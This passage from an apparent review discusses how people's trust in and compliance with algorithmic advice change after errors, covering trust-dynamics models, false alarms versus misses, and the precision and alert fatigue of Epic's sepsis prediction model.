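The same mistakes seem to reduce people's reliance on algorithms more than their reliance on other people. In four studies by Dietvorst and colleagues, seeing the model perform always lowered confidence in the model, but seeing the human perform lowered confidence in the human in only one. Prahl and Van Swol (2017) found no general preference for human advice, but bad advice reduced the use of automated advice more than that of human advice. Berger and colleagues (2021) found that people relied equally on unfamiliar human and algorithmic advisers, and that a difference appeared only after people had seen them err.

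In *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion with Transparency*, Bohlen, Kruschel and colleagues (2025) confirmed, with 280 people, a 2018 finding by Dietvorst and co-authors that people use an algorithm more when they can adjust its forecasts. Participants learned the algorithm's average error in advance but chose whether to use it before seeing any of its forecasts, so the study does not test what happens after people see errors.

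People may initially be more willing to follow current AI systems than earlier algorithms. In an experiment with feedback, Jones and colleagues found that students adopted an AI adviser's answer 83% of the time and a human adviser's 65% of the time. Having a perfect record rather than a half-right one increased adoption more for the AI than for the human. This is consistent with errors reducing compliance more for machines than for humans, but "aversion" is a poor name for this pattern when people still follow the machine more often overall.

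### Stated and observed accuracy

Institutions usually tell staff how accurate a tool is before staff have seen it work. In *Understanding the Effect of Accuracy on Trust in Machine Learning Models*, Yin, Wortman Vaughan and Wallach (2019) ran large randomised experiments on how laypeople respond to such claims. The experiments measured how often participants revised their predictions to match a model's. Stated and observed accuracy both affected trust, but stated accuracy had less influence once participants had seen the model perform.

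The low trust model has no place for a stated accuracy except in $b$, where its influence never fades. An alternative is to treat the claim as if the person had already seen $n_0$ cases with the stated error rate $e_0$:

$$S = \frac{n_0\,e_0 + \text{errors seen}}{n_0 + \text{predictions seen}}$$

Suppose users give a tool's stated accuracy as much weight as 20 observed cases ($n_0 = 20$). Before they have used either tool, the history term is 0.05 for a tool with a stated accuracy of 95% and 0.40 for one with a stated accuracy of 60%. After each tool makes nine errors in 20 cases, the terms are 0.25 and 0.43. The gap has halved, and it keeps shrinking with experience. The value of $n_0$ is a guess and still needs to be estimated.

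Rechkemmer and Yin (2022), in *When Confidence Meets Accuracy*, added the model's confidence in each prediction to this kind of experiment. Confidence changed people's beliefs about the model's accuracy, but the model's stated and observed accuracy generally had more effect on whether people followed its predictions.

People who are told a model's overall accuracy can also rely on that figure instead of their impressions from individual cases. In a second experiment with 466 people, Lu and Yin told workers after the first 20 tasks that the model had been right in either 50% or 80% of them. This figure affected how much workers relied on the model afterward, and the model's agreement with their own views no longer had a significant effect. A court that cannot show a judge the outcome of each case could therefore influence compliance by reporting the tool's accuracy every quarter, although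 it would have to estimate the outcomes for people it had detained.

Participants saw these figures as summaries between two blocks of tasks. The results therefore show that people respond to information about accuracy, but not how compliance changes from one error to the next.

### Early and late errors

With either the running average or the fading memory, errors at the start do no more lasting damage to compliance than errors at the end. In the ten-case example, a fading memory with a weight of 0.9 gives compliance of 0.47 after the tenth case if the two errors came first and 0.42 if they came last.

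Nourani, King and Ragan (2020) tested whether the timing of errors affects trust. They showed people the output of an image classifier with the same overall accuracy but placed its errors either at the beginning or at the end. Among people who knew the subject well, those who saw errors early trusted the system less for the rest of the session, while those who saw correct results at the start adjusted their trust as they went along. Novices relied on the system too much because they could not recognise its errors. A model that gives every error the same weight for every user would not reproduce either result.

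Chacon, Kausel and Reyes (2022) followed 401 people who made financial predictions over 18 days with advice from a human or an algorithm. People used inaccurate advice less when it came from an algorithm. This penalty grew quickly at first and then levelled off. The researchers describe this as evidence that first impressions matter, but they compared accurate with inaccurate advisers rather than early with late errors. The same pattern would also appear if people gradually forgot earlier errors while the error rate stayed the same.

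If early errors do have a lasting effect, one possible reason is that people stop checking a tool's predictions. A doctor who gives up on it in the first week will not notice that it was right in the second. The low trust model assumes that she compares every prediction with its outcome. To include this effect, a modeller would have to make the chance of noticing a correct prediction fall along with compliance.

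### False alarms and misses

In the formula, a false alarm and a missed case each count as one error. Researchers who study warning systems treat them separately because they concern different behaviour. They use "compliance" to mean acting when the alarm sounds, which here is J for high-risk advice, and "reliance" to mean staying passive when it is silent, which is J for low-risk advice. One would naturally expect false alarms to lower J for high-risk advice and misses to lower J for low-risk advice.

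Dixon, Wickens and McCarley (2007) tested how an automated aid's errors affect compliance (responding to its alarms) and reliance (assuming all is well when it is silent). In their experiment, 32 students did a tracking task while the aid helped them monitor a system for faults. An aid prone to misses seemed to reduce only reliance. An aid prone to false alarms reduced both reliance and compliance, and also hurt overall performance more. One explanation is that people notice false alarms more easily, because each one interrupts them needlessly, and then come to distrust the whole system. The sample is small, and students at a simulator differ from nurses on a ward, but the result counts against combining misses and false alarms into a single error rate.

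The distinction matters a lot when the condition is rare. Suppose 20 of 1,000 patients have sepsis, and a tool flags 18 of them along with 98 others. It is wrong in 100 of 1,000 cases, so $e$ is 0.10, and with $b = 0.5$ and $a = 0.4$ the low trust model predicts compliance of 0.46. But 98 of the 116 alerts are false, so a clinician who judges the tool only by its alerts sees an error rate of 84%, and her compliance with them would be 0.16. The tool is wrong about only 2 of the 884 patients it doesn't flag, so she has little reason to distrust it in those cases.

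If high-risk and low-risk advice have separate compliance rates, the equation for each rate needs separate coefficients for false alarms and misses. If Dixon and colleagues are right, only one of these four coefficients, the one for misses in the high-risk equation, is close to zero.

### Whether compliance falls in a straight line

To test for a linear relationship, an experiment must vary the error rate over at least three levels and show people the outcomes. The first experiment by Jones and colleagues did both. It had the same design as the experiment without feedback, except that the 123 students learned the correct answer after each conversation.

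Each student felt unsure of their answer to the fifth question, so some would have changed it even without advice. Jones and colleagues estimated this share at 40% on average, based on the students' confidence ratings. The values of J in the table use that figure as the agreement rate without advice.

| Errors in the first four conversations | Adopted the assistant's answer | J |
|---|---|---|
| None | 95% | 0.92 |
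| Half | 80% | 0.67 |
| All | 61% | 0.35 |

A straight line between the top and bottom values passes through 0.63 in the middle, close to the observed 0.67. But each group had only about 40 students, so the middle value could easily be off by 0.2, and a moderately curved line would also fit. The experiment also has no data for error rates between 0% and 50%, where most real tools would fall. The results rule out a threshold at which everyone stops following the advice, because students who saw the assistant make four errors out of four still followed it often.

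They also contradict the rule in Raji and Liu's appendix that $a$ equals $b$, under which compliance would be zero after only errors. A third experiment, which assigned feedback at random, is a harder test because the student had answered the final question correctly with about 95% confidence. Students with feedback adopted the assistant's false answer 67% of the time after four correct answers and 21% after four wrong ones. When the assistant gave only an answer, without conversation, the rates were 25% and 6%.

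The absolute fall in compliance therefore varies widely, at roughly 57, 46 and 19 percentage points in the three comparisons. As a fraction of the starting level, the falls are 62%, 69% and 76%. This suggests that errors remove a similar proportion of whatever compliance was there to begin with:

$$J = b\,(1 - k\,S)$$

with $k$ around 0.7. Three comparisons among psychology students are too few to establish this. Still, a modeller who applies one value of $a$ to people with very different baselines should check whether a common $k$ fits better.

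Neither form includes people's confidence in their own judgment. In one of their studies, Dietvorst and colleagues paid some participants for any forecast within 20 percentiles of the truth instead of five. This raised participants' confidence in their own forecasts but barely changed their confidence in the model, and fewer of them chose the model. In the other studies, most people who were equally confident in the model and the human still chose the human. Seeing the model err seems to lower compliance mainly by removing the model's perceived advantage.

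Adding the person's own error rate to the equation would not fully capture this, because seeing their own mistakes hardly changed people's confidence in themselves. A researcher would do better to ask decision-makers how often they think they and the tool are right, and to use the difference between the two estimates as a second predictor of J. Two doctors who have seen the tool make the same errors could then differ in compliance, and a model based only on the tool's record would attribute that difference to $b$.

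## Models in which trust rises after correct advice and falls after errors

In the low trust model, compliance can never rise above its baseline, $b$, even after a hundred correct predictions in a row. Under this model, a nurse who starts out sceptical of a sepsis alert could never become less sceptical than at the start, however well the alert performed.

Research on how people supervise automated systems has produced models without this ceiling. In these models, trust rises after a success and falls after a failure, often by different amounts. Some also include people's confidence in their own skill.

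Most of these models predict the trust that people report on a rating scale, so a modeller who wants J needs another equation. Yang, Schemanske and Searle (2021), in *Toward quantifying trust dynamics*, cite two earlier studies in which operators used automation when their trust in it exceeded their confidence in themselves, and took manual control when it did not. With trust $T$ and self-confidence $C$ both on a scale from 0 to 1, a smooth version of this rule is

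$$J = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-s(T - C)}}$$

where $s$ sets how sharply compliance responds to the difference. With $s = 10$ and trust of 0.75, a doctor whose self-confidence is 0.6 follows 82% of conflicting advice, and one whose self-confidence is 0.9 follows 18%. The curve and the value of $s$ are illustrations and would need fitting to decisions.

### A time-series equation for trust

Lee and Moray (1992), in *Trust, Control Strategies and Allocation of Function in Human-Machine Systems*, had people run a simulated pasteurisation plant. It had two pumps and a heater, and participants could control each of them by hand or leave it on automatic. They completed 60 trials over three days, with pump faults on trials 26 and 40, and rated their trust on a ten-point scale after each trial. Raeth and Reising (1998), in *Building the LEM2\*R3 Model of Pilot Trust and Dynamic Workload Allocation*, give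 the fitted equation, which with the products multiplied out is

$$T_t = 0.57\,T_{t-1} + 0.062\,P_t - 0.013\,P_{t-1} - 0.74\,F_t + 0.296\,F_{t-1}$$

$P$ is the joint performance of operator and automation, as a percentage of the best possible. $F$ is the size of the fault, coded from 1 to 4 for deviations of 15% to 35%, and 0 if there is no fault. The table shows predicted trust when performance stays at 80 and a fault of size 4 occurs.

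| Trial | Fault lasts one trial | Fault continues |
|---|---|---|
| Before the fault | 9.1 | 9.1 |
| First trial with the fault | 6.2 | 6.2 |
| One trial later | 8.6 | 5.6 |
| Two trials later | 8.8 | 5.4 |
| Long run | 9.1 | 5.0 |

After the brief fault, five sixths of the lost trust returns in the next trial. In practice, a fault would also lower performance. If performance drops from 80 to 60 during the faulty trial, trust falls by 4.2 points rather than 3.0, and one trial later it is still about one point below its level before the fault.

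The coefficient of 0.57 works like the memory weight $m$ and is much lower than the 0.9 in the earlier examples. After four trials, about 11% of an initial difference in trust remains. Moray told Raeth and Reising that adding information from two or three trials back did not improve the fit. But each trial was a period of running a plant, so we cannot infer from the coefficient how many alerts a clinician remembers.

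The equation can predict trust beyond the end of the rating scale. With perfect performance and no faults, predicted trust settles at 11.4 out of 10. The equation also predicts that when a large fault stops after many trials, trust jumps by the same three points that it lost when the fault began. The actual ratings looked less symmetrical. According to Yang and colleagues, they rose mildly while the pump was reliable and dropped sharply after the faults. *Trust Modeling and Estimation in Human-Autonomy Interactions* (2025) accounts for this asymmetry by switching between several linear equations, so that trust can respond differently to good and bad performance.

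Lee's (1992) doctoral thesis, *Trust, self-confidence, and operators' adaptation to automation*, came closer to compliance by modelling how much people used the automatic controllers. A time-series model based on trust, self-confidence and individual biases explained between 60.9% and 86.5% of the variance. These figures may overstate how much trust and self-confidence explain, because this type of model normally also uses the previous value of whatever it predicts, and people who left a pump on automatic in one trial probably tended to do so in the next. The individual biases also improve the fit without explaining how experience changes behaviour. It is more reassuring that the model also described people's use of automation in a further experiment with different faults.

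In another of Lee's experiments, people monitored automation more often when they did not trust it, so distrust did not stop them from noticing how it performed. A distrustful clinician who clicks past an alert may not notice whether it was correct, since nothing then keeps the prediction in front of her.

### Counting successes and failures with different weights

Guo and Yang (2020), in *Modeling and Predicting Trust Dynamics in Human-Robot Teaming*, describe a person's trust with two running totals, $\alpha$ for good experiences and $\beta$ for bad ones. A success adds $w_s$ to $\alpha$, and a failure adds $w_f$ to $\beta$. Predicted trust is

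$$T = \frac{\alpha}{\alpha + \beta}$$

This is the mean of a Beta distribution, a probability distribution over the values from 0 to 1, so trust stays within that range. When each weight is 1, $1 - T$ is the previous section's history term that treats a tool's stated accuracy as a number of cases already seen.

In the table, $\alpha$ starts at 8, $\beta$ starts at 2 and a success adds 1. A failure adds either 1 or 3.

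| Experience so far | Trust, failure adds 1 | Trust, failure adds 3 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Two successes | 0.83 | 0.83 |
| Then one failure | 0.77 | 0.67 |
| Then five successes | 0.83 | 0.75 |
| Ten more successes | 0.89 | 0.83 |
| Then one failure | 0.86 | 0.76 |

With the heavier weight, it takes 15 successes rather than five to undo the first failure. In general the number is

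$$n = \frac{w_f}{w_s}\cdot\frac{\alpha}{\beta}$$

where $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are the totals just before the failure. The second failure lowers trust less than the first because more experience has accumulated, but it would again take 15 successes to undo.

A heavier weight on failures also affects where trust ends up. If a tool is right with probability $r$, long-run trust is

$$T = \frac{r\,w_s}{r\,w_s + (1-r)\,w_f}$$

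If correct advice and errors count equally, trust approaches the tool's accuracy. If errors count three times as much, trust approaches 0.75 for a tool that is right 90% of the time, 0.57 at 80% and 0.44 at 70%. Raising the error rate from 0 to 10% therefore lowers trust by 0.25, and raising it from 10% to 20% lowers it by another 0.18, whereas in the linear error model the two drops would be equal. If a hospital's staff behaved like this, improving a good tool would raise their trust more than improving a mediocre one by the same amount.

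Guo and Yang tested the model on data from 39 people who controlled four simulated drones while checking their images for threats. The drones' threat detection was 70%, 80% or 90% reliable, and each person rated their trust after each of 100 trials. To predict one person's trust, the model used the parameters of the other 38, that person's first ten ratings and then every tenth rating. On a scale from 0 to 1, its root-mean-square error was 0.072, compared with 0.101 for a model of Lee and Moray's type and 0.139 for Optimo, a model that treats trust as a hidden variable. Guo and Yang had modified both comparison models to use only the drones' performance, so Optimo could not use people's behaviour as it normally would.

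When the model received only every 25th rating, its error rose to 0.085, so part of its accuracy comes from regularly asking people how much they trust the machine. A useful comparison would have been a prediction that trust stays at the last rating. Most people's trust settled after the early trials, so this simple prediction might also have been accurate.

Some people did not fit the model. One group's trust kept fluctuating, and four people reported almost no trust throughout. For those four, a low baseline describes the data as well as any history term could.

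In the Beta model, as with the running average, the order of past cases doesn't affect trust, and a new case hardly changes it after hundreds of others. Guo and Yang assume that the machine's reliability is constant, so if a hospital updates its tool, a modeller would have to give older cases less weight.

### How far one success or failure moves trust

Yang and colleagues measured these rises and falls in trust directly. They asked 75 adults to recognise pictures they had seen earlier. In each of 40 trials, participants chose one of two pictures, saw an automated aid's recommendation and made a final choice. They then learned whether the final choice was right and rated their trust in the aid from 0 to 100. The aid was right 70%, 80% or 90% of the time.

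| Own first answer | Aid's recommendation | Final answer | Average change in trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Right | Right | +1.9 |
| Wrong | Right | Wrong | +1.6 |
| Right | Right | Right | +1.2 |
| Right | Wrong | Right | −3.7 |
| Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | −4.2 |
| Right | Wrong | Wrong | −5.0 |

A wrong recommendation changed trust 3.1 times as much as a correct one when people were right both before and after seeing the advice, and 2.6 times as much when they were wrong both times. Yang and colleagues conclude that failures affect trust more than successes do, which is consistent with earlier research.

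In the Beta model, even with equal weights, a failure moves trust $T/(1-T)$ times as far as a success, because trust that is already high has little room to rise. At a trust level of 0.75, that factor is 3, so a measured ratio of 3 should not be used as $w_f/w_s$. By the end of the experiment, average trust was 57, 74 and 82 in the three reliability groups, so most of the measured imbalance could come from how high people's trust already was. Guo and Yang's estimates are better evidence of unequal weights, because their model accounts for this effect and they still found that $w_f$ was generally larger than $w_s$.

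A correct recommendation raised trust more if the person's own first answer had been wrong, so a novice's trust in the same tool should rise faster than an expert's. The corresponding difference for wrong recommendations (5.0 versus 4.2 points) was only marginally significant.

People who had followed a wrong recommendation away from a correct answer lost more trust than people who had kept their answer (5.0 against 3.7 points). If this holds for clinicians, those who act on a false alarm will lose more trust in the tool than those who override it. People who comply often would then lose more trust from each error than sceptics do, which would bring the two groups' levels of trust closer together. But participants chose whether to change their answers, so those who changed may have differed in other ways, such as how sure they had been.

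A model in which trust rises and falls by fixed amounts could not describe trust for long. If trust rose by 1.2 after each correct recommendation and fell by 3.7 after each error, it would hold steady only if the aid were right about 76% of the time. At any other accuracy, trust would drift to one end of the scale. The changes therefore need to shrink with experience, as in the Beta model, or depend on the current level of trust, as in Lee and Moray's equation.

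### Trust as a hidden state

Clinicians do not rate their trust after each patient, so a model for hospital records has to infer it from their decisions. Li, Lu and Yin (2023) do this in *Modeling Human Trust and Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision Making* by treating trust as an unobserved state that changes from case to case and determines how likely the person is to rely on the AI. Wang and Baiocchi cite the paper as evidence that trust changes with the algorithm's performance and with other circumstances.

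*When To Seek Help* (2024) uses a simple model of the same family for people who supervise a robot. Trust is either high or low, and its next state depends on its current state, the latest experience, the difficulty of the task and what the robot did. The chance that the person relies on the robot depends on trust and difficulty. Fitting the model to sequences of decisions gives the probabilities of moving between the trust states and of relying on the robot in each state.

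Suppose that a clinician follows 80% of conflicting advice when her trust is high and 20% when it is low. An error moves her from high to low trust with probability 0.4, and a correct prediction moves her from low to high with probability 0.1. If the tool makes an error while her trust is high, her expected compliance falls from 80% to 56%. It recovers slowly, to 66% after five correct predictions and 72% after ten. With an error rate of 20%, she spends half her time in each state and her long-run compliance is 50%.

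Each clinician's compliance changes in jumps, as it does under a threshold rule with two moderate levels. As a result, the records show overrides in runs. If high and low trust are equally likely at first, three overrides in a row make low trust about 98% likely, provided that the clinician's trust state has not changed during the run. Runs could also have other causes, such as a busy afternoon or a series of similar patients.

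If a model leaves out task difficulty, its fitted "trust" could simply reflect which cases were hard. *When To Seek Help* partly accounts for this by including task difficulty as a variable.

Both kinds of model assume that people have a definite level of trust at every moment. *Modeling the quantum-like dynamics of human reliability ratings in Human-AI interactions* (2025) compares this view with one in which a person's judgment of an AI's reliability need not have a definite value until someone asks for it. If the question helps form the judgment, asking for a rating after every trial of an experiment may change the trust being measured.

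### Learning which advice to follow

None of these models lets people learn to recognise the cases in which a tool tends to fail. Wang and Baiocchi's calibrated reliance process does. In it, the probability that an advised decision agrees with the recommendation is

$$A_0 + c + kS \ \text{ if the recommendation is correct,} \qquad A_0 + c - kS \ \text{ if it is wrong}$$

As before, $A_0$ is the agreement rate without advice, $c$ is the immediate effect of advice and $k$ is the effect of the history. $S$ measures how often past cases came with advice, with recent cases counting more. Average agreement is $A_0 + c + kS(1 - 2e)$, where $e$ is the error rate. For a choice between two options, the share of correct decisions rises by $kS$ at any error rate, because accepting more correct advice and rejecting more wrong advice both improve accuracy.

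With $A_0 = 0.7$, $c = 0.1$, $k = 0.1$ and a tool that is right 80% of the time, agreement rises from 80% to 86% as $S$ goes from 0 to 1, while correct decisions rise from 68% to 78%. Agreement would stay constant only if the tool were right half of the time.

Compliance can also stay the same when the tool is better, if people improve more at rejecting wrong advice than at accepting correct advice. The table shows 100 cases in which the recommendation conflicts with the default decision.

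| | At first | With experience |
|---|---|---|
| Correct advice followed | 18 of 60 | 27 of 60 |
| Wrong advice followed | 12 of 40 | 3 of 40 |
| Compliance | 30% | 30% |
| Correct decisions | 46 | 64 |

A hospital that monitored only its override rate would see no change here, although its staff now make 18 more correct decisions in every 100 conflicts. The rate would also stay the same if the columns were swapped and staff made 18 fewer correct decisions. To detect either change, the hospital needs to know which recommendations were right.

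Wang and Baiocchi chose this process as a stylised example and did not fit it to data. Its least convincing feature is that $S$ grows whenever the person sees advice, even if they never learn an outcome. In experiments by Jones and colleagues, students who got no feedback followed an assistant as readily after four wrong answers as after four right ones. A modeller could instead make $S$ depend on advised cases with a known outcome. To keep compliance with wrong advice from turning negative, $k$ must not exceed $c$.

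### When the decision determines what a person can learn

Acting on a high-risk prediction hides the outcome in pretrial cases, whereas in medicine the outcome often stays hidden when no one acts. *Is Your Machine Better Than You?* (De Véricourt and Gurkan, 2023) analyses a person who supervises a machine in repeated high-stakes decisions, such as whether to perform a biopsy. She tries to make the best choice for each patient, not to test the machine, and learns about the machine only from the cases in which she acts.

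An invented example shows how misleading such cases can be. Among 1,000 patients, 100 have cancer. A doctor would suspect 70 of these cancers, and a machine would flag 90. Each would also raise a false alarm for 90 of the 900 healthy patients. The doctor's mistakes are independent of the machine's. Only a biopsy reveals who has cancer.

| | Among all 100 cancers | Among cancers found if the doctor chooses whom to biopsy | Among cancers found if the machine chooses |
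|---|---|---|---|
| Doctor suspects | 70 | 70 of 70 | 63 of 90 |
| Machine flags | 90 | 63 of 70 | 90 of 90 |

If the doctor relies on her own judgment, her records show that she caught every known cancer and the machine missed seven. She has no record of the 27 cancers that only the machine would have found. If she defers to the machine instead, it appears to miss nothing, and it would appear that way even if it were worse than she is.

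The biopsies do provide some evidence in the machine's favour. When the doctor chooses, 90 of her biopsies turn out to be unnecessary, and the machine would have avoided 81 of them. Her view of which is better therefore depends on how she weighs seven missed cancers against 81 unnecessary biopsies. If she considers one missed cancer worse than about 12 unnecessary biopsies, she will wrongly prefer her own judgment.

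A careful person would allow for the patients she did not biopsy. The decision-maker in de Véricourt and Gurkan's model updates her belief with Bayes' rule. If $\pi$ is her probability that the machine is better, the rule for each new case is

$$\log\frac{\pi_{\text{new}}}{1-\pi_{\text{new}}} = \log\frac{\pi_{\text{old}}}{1-\pi_{\text{old}}} + \log\frac{P(\text{result if the machine is better})}{P(\text{result if it is not})}$$

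In the simplest version of De Véricourt and Gurkan's model, a doctor learns nothing about the machine's accuracy from a patient she doesn't biopsy. Their benchmark has her do a biopsy only when her own assessment is positive, so she keeps gathering evidence whatever she thinks of the machine. Once the machine influences her, her belief about it affects which patients she biopsies. If she trusts it when it advises against a biopsy, she no longer does the biopsies that could prove it wrong. If she distrusts it, she ignores the additional patients it flags and never finds the cancers among them. She may therefore never learn whether she or the machine is better, even though she interprets every result correctly.

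This gives another explanation for persistent overrides. *Machines can make better decisions than humans*, a summary from ESMT Berlin, where both researchers work, points out that people who systematically override an algorithm may do so because their work setting keeps them from learning how good it is, rather than because they are averse to algorithms.

The model is theoretical, but a hospital could check for the problem. Cancers that nobody suspected are often diagnosed later, perhaps at another hospital, so linking the machine's old predictions to these diagnoses would recover some of the missing outcomes, though it could take years. Where a check is cheap and harmless, the hospital could also test a random sample of the cases in which nobody acted. A modeller should account for missing outcomes too, by counting a case in the history term only if the decision-maker could have learned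 its outcome.

### Whose trust the models describe

The trust equations were fitted to data from volunteers in simulations, not professionals deciding real cases. Participants in the drone and picture experiments were on average about 24 and 23 years old, and earned ten dollars plus a bonus of up to five. Raeth and Reising describe Lee and Moray's participants as inexperienced. In the picture task, people learned the result within seconds, and the session took about half an hour. A radiologist has years of practice and may wait weeks for a result, so her weights for successes and failures could be very different from theirs.

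Raeth and Reising adapted Lee and Moray's equation for military pilots. They replaced the values from the previous trial with a weighted average over a longer history and made trust recover less when danger is high. They simulated a ground attack in which a decision aid fails twice. Predicted trust fell to 46% and 45% for an experienced pilot, and to 45% and 42% for an inexperienced one. The simulation used no data from pilots, and the difference between the two pilots follows from the assumption that inexperienced pilots give more weight to recent events. Raeth and Reising call the model a preliminary step.

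Measuring the same people repeatedly is not enough to show that trust changes with experience. *Understanding Trust and Reliance Development in AI Advice* (Kahr, Rooks and colleagues, 2024) examined how the trust people accumulated in earlier interactions correlates with their trust in later ones. A history term would produce such a correlation, but so would stable differences in how trusting people are. Separating the two explanations requires comparing each person's trust before and after the tool succeeds or fails.

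Assistants based on large language models fit these equations poorly. Wang and Baiocchi exclude them from their framework because their output is long free text that depends on the user's prompt and can change as they gather information about the user. Guo and Yang's totals require a clear success or failure, but a long answer may be partly right and partly wrong. If an assistant adapts to a doctor's preferences, she may also follow it more because its answers have moved closer to her views, without any change in her trust.

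## Telling the mechanisms apart in records of decisions

Suppose a hospital lowers the score at which its tool flags a patient, and over the following months clinicians follow a smaller share of its advice. Under the capacity constraint model, the share falls because there are more flags, and under the low trust model, it falls because there are more errors. The new cut-off increased both, so the hospital's records fit either model.

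Suppose 100 of 1,000 patients are truly high-risk. With a strict cut-off, the tool flags 50 patients, 30 of them correctly. It makes 90 errors, of which 20 are false alarms and 70 are missed patients. With a loose cut-off, it flags 300 patients, 80 of them correctly, and makes 240 errors, of which 220 are false alarms and 20 are missed patients. Loosening the cut-off therefore raises the share of patients flagged from 5% to 30% and the error rate from 9% to 24%.

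Suppose that every case comes with advice and that compliance falls from 46.4% to 40.4%. The low trust model fits these figures exactly with $b = 0.5$ and $a = 0.4$, and the capacity model fits them exactly with $b = 0.476$ and $a = 0.24$. If $a_2$ is the sensitivity to high-risk predictions and $a_3$ the sensitivity to errors, any combination also fits as long as

$$0.25\,a_2 + 0.15\,a_3 = 0.06$$

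Data from a third setting could help to choose between the combinations, while data on more patients would only reduce the uncertainty about the size of the fall. In the table, precision means the share of flags that are correct.

| Setting | Flags (correct) | High-risk share | Error rate | J, capacity model | J, low trust model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict cut-off | 50 (30) | 5% | 9% | 46.4% | 46.4% |
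| Loose cut-off | 300 (80) | 30% | 24% | 40.4% | 40.4% |
| More flags than the strict cut-off, same precision | 150 (90) | 15% | 7% | 44.0% | 47.2% |
| As many flags as the loose cut-off, lower precision | 300 (40) | 30% | 32% | 40.4% | 37.2% |

In the third row, the two models predict changes in opposite directions from the strict cut-off. The error rate falls there, even though the tool raises three times as many flags, because it misses far fewer patients. If $y$ is the share of patients who are truly high-risk and $v$ is precision, the error rate is

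$$e = y + g\,(1 - 2v)$$

Extra flags at constant precision lower the error rate if precision is above 50% and raise it if precision is below 50%. The tool seems equally accurate only to a clinician who judges it by its flags and ignores its misses. An analyst who doesn't know which errors people notice should enter false alarms and misses separately.

### A widely used sepsis alert

The Epic Sepsis Model, a tool from the hospital software company Epic Systems, shows how easily alert volume and accuracy get mixed up in practice. Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021), in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested its first version on 38,455 hospitalisations at the University of Michigan. At the hospital's cut-off, the tool generated alerts in 6,971 hospitalisations, or 18%. Sepsis occurred in 2,552, and the tool missed 1,709 of these, so only 843 alerts,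 about 12%, were correct. Counting both misses and false alarms, the tool was wrong in about 20% of hospitalisations.

According to Fierce Healthcare's *Epic's widely used sepsis prediction model falls short among Michigan Medicine patients*, Epic replied that the cut-off was relatively low and that a higher one would reduce false positives. A higher cut-off would also reduce the total number of alerts. If clinicians then followed a larger share of them, the hospital would not know whether the improvement came from fewer false positives or from fewer alerts overall.

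Precision also depends on what counts as one prediction. The 12% is calculated per hospitalisation. Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking Debate, Researchers Question Validity of Epic's Sepsis Prediction Model* reports that clinicians who re-evaluated patients whenever the score exceeded the cut-off would have to evaluate 109 patients to find one who developed sepsis within four hours. That is a precision of less than 1%. A nurse who sees every alert and a doctor who remembers one alert per patient could form very different estimates of the error rate.

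During the pandemic, the number of alerts rose even though the cut-off did not change. Wong, Cao and colleagues (2021), in *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals*, compared the third week before each health system's first COVID-19 case with the third week after it. The number of patients fell by 35%, but alerts rose from 953 to 1,363 a day, and the share of patients with an alert rose from 9% to 21%. The University of Michigan paused its alerts in April 2020 after nurses complained of too many. Wong and colleagues suggest that the tool may have become less accurate with unfamiliar patients, or may have correctly flagged more sick people than staff could handle, but they did not measure its accuracy.

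Epic released a second version of its sepsis prediction model in 2022. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested it on 227,091 hospital encounters in four health systems. Precision was 13% to 26% for the new version and 7% to 14% for the old one when each version's cut-off was set to catch 60% of sepsis cases. More than 100 organisations still used the old version in August 2025.

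None of these three studies measured whether clinicians followed the alerts. The commentary *When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient* reports that staff at one major health system acknowledged only 13% of the first version's alerts in 2023. It attributes the low rate to alert fatigue and workflow burden as much as to the model's failure, but a single rate cannot show how much each contributed.

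A change over time is only slightly more informative. *Alert to Action* tracks sepsis alerts in 14 hospitals of the Ochsner Health system from March to September 2022. The share of alerts that staff acted on rose from 8.7% to 12.2%, while the number of alerts per inpatient day fell. This fits the capacity model. But the low trust model could also explain the rise if the remaining alerts were more accurate, and so could the staff's six additional months of practice.

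### Too many alerts or too many wrong ones

Researchers use "alert fatigue" for both the effects of alert volume and the effects of errors. Wong, Otles and colleagues use it for the burden of a tool that alerts on 18% of patients and still misses most sepsis. Raji and Liu cite the same study to support their low trust model, as evidence that even a few bad predictions can cause alert fatigue. The study assessed alert fatigue by comparing the clinical value of different alerting strategies and did not record how clinicians responded, so it supports neither mechanism.

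Sometimes only one meaning of "alert fatigue" fits the data. TechTarget's *Epic's pediatric sepsis model misses two-thirds of ED cases* warns that the model's 3% precision could cause alert fatigue. The model caught 36% of 189 sepsis cases among 166,943 emergency visits. These figures imply roughly 2,300 alerts, or 1.4% of visits, so any fatigue would have to come mainly from alerts being wrong rather than from their number.

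*Alarm fatigue in healthcare* (Michels, Gilbert and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 32 publications and found no agreed definition of alarm fatigue. Its working definition refers to repeated exposure to "frequent or non-actionable alarms", which covers both causes, and also includes emotional strain. Alarm fatigue was most often measured by questionnaire, but a nurse can score high on one and still respond to every alarm.

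Computer security has the same problem. *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (2026) defines alert fatigue as emerging when any of three measures exceeds a local limit: the false positive rate, the share of alerts that nobody investigates, or the decline in analysts' accuracy during a shift. The false positive rate describes the tool, so a team could have alert fatigue under this definition even if its analysts investigated every alert and made no mistakes.

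*Outlier detection for patient monitoring and alerting* (2026) compares its own alerts with drug safety alerts by assuming that override rates in earlier research closely approximate false alert rates. If that were true everywhere, compliance would depend only on precision, and the number of alerts would have no effect. An analyst who makes this assumption cannot use the data to test the capacity model.

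### Changes that isolate each mechanism

To isolate one mechanism, an analyst needs a change that affects its history term and leaves the others alone.

| Mechanism | What should change | What should stay constant | Predicted effect on compliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capacity constraint | Number of high-risk flags | Precision and advised share | Falls as flags increase |
| Low trust | Precision | Number of flags and advised share | Rises as precision increases |
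| Exposure | Advised share | High-risk share and error rate of the predictions | Rises as the share increases |

Suppressing repeated alerts changes little besides the number of alerts. In their 2026 study, Wong and colleagues simulated a rule that suppresses further alerts for eight hours after each one. It substantially reduced the number of alerts, but precision remained low. A hospital could introduce such a rule on some wards before others and compare responses to each patient's first alert, which the rule leaves in place. This would measure the effect of having fewer repeats, which may be larger than the effect of having fewer alerts about different patients.

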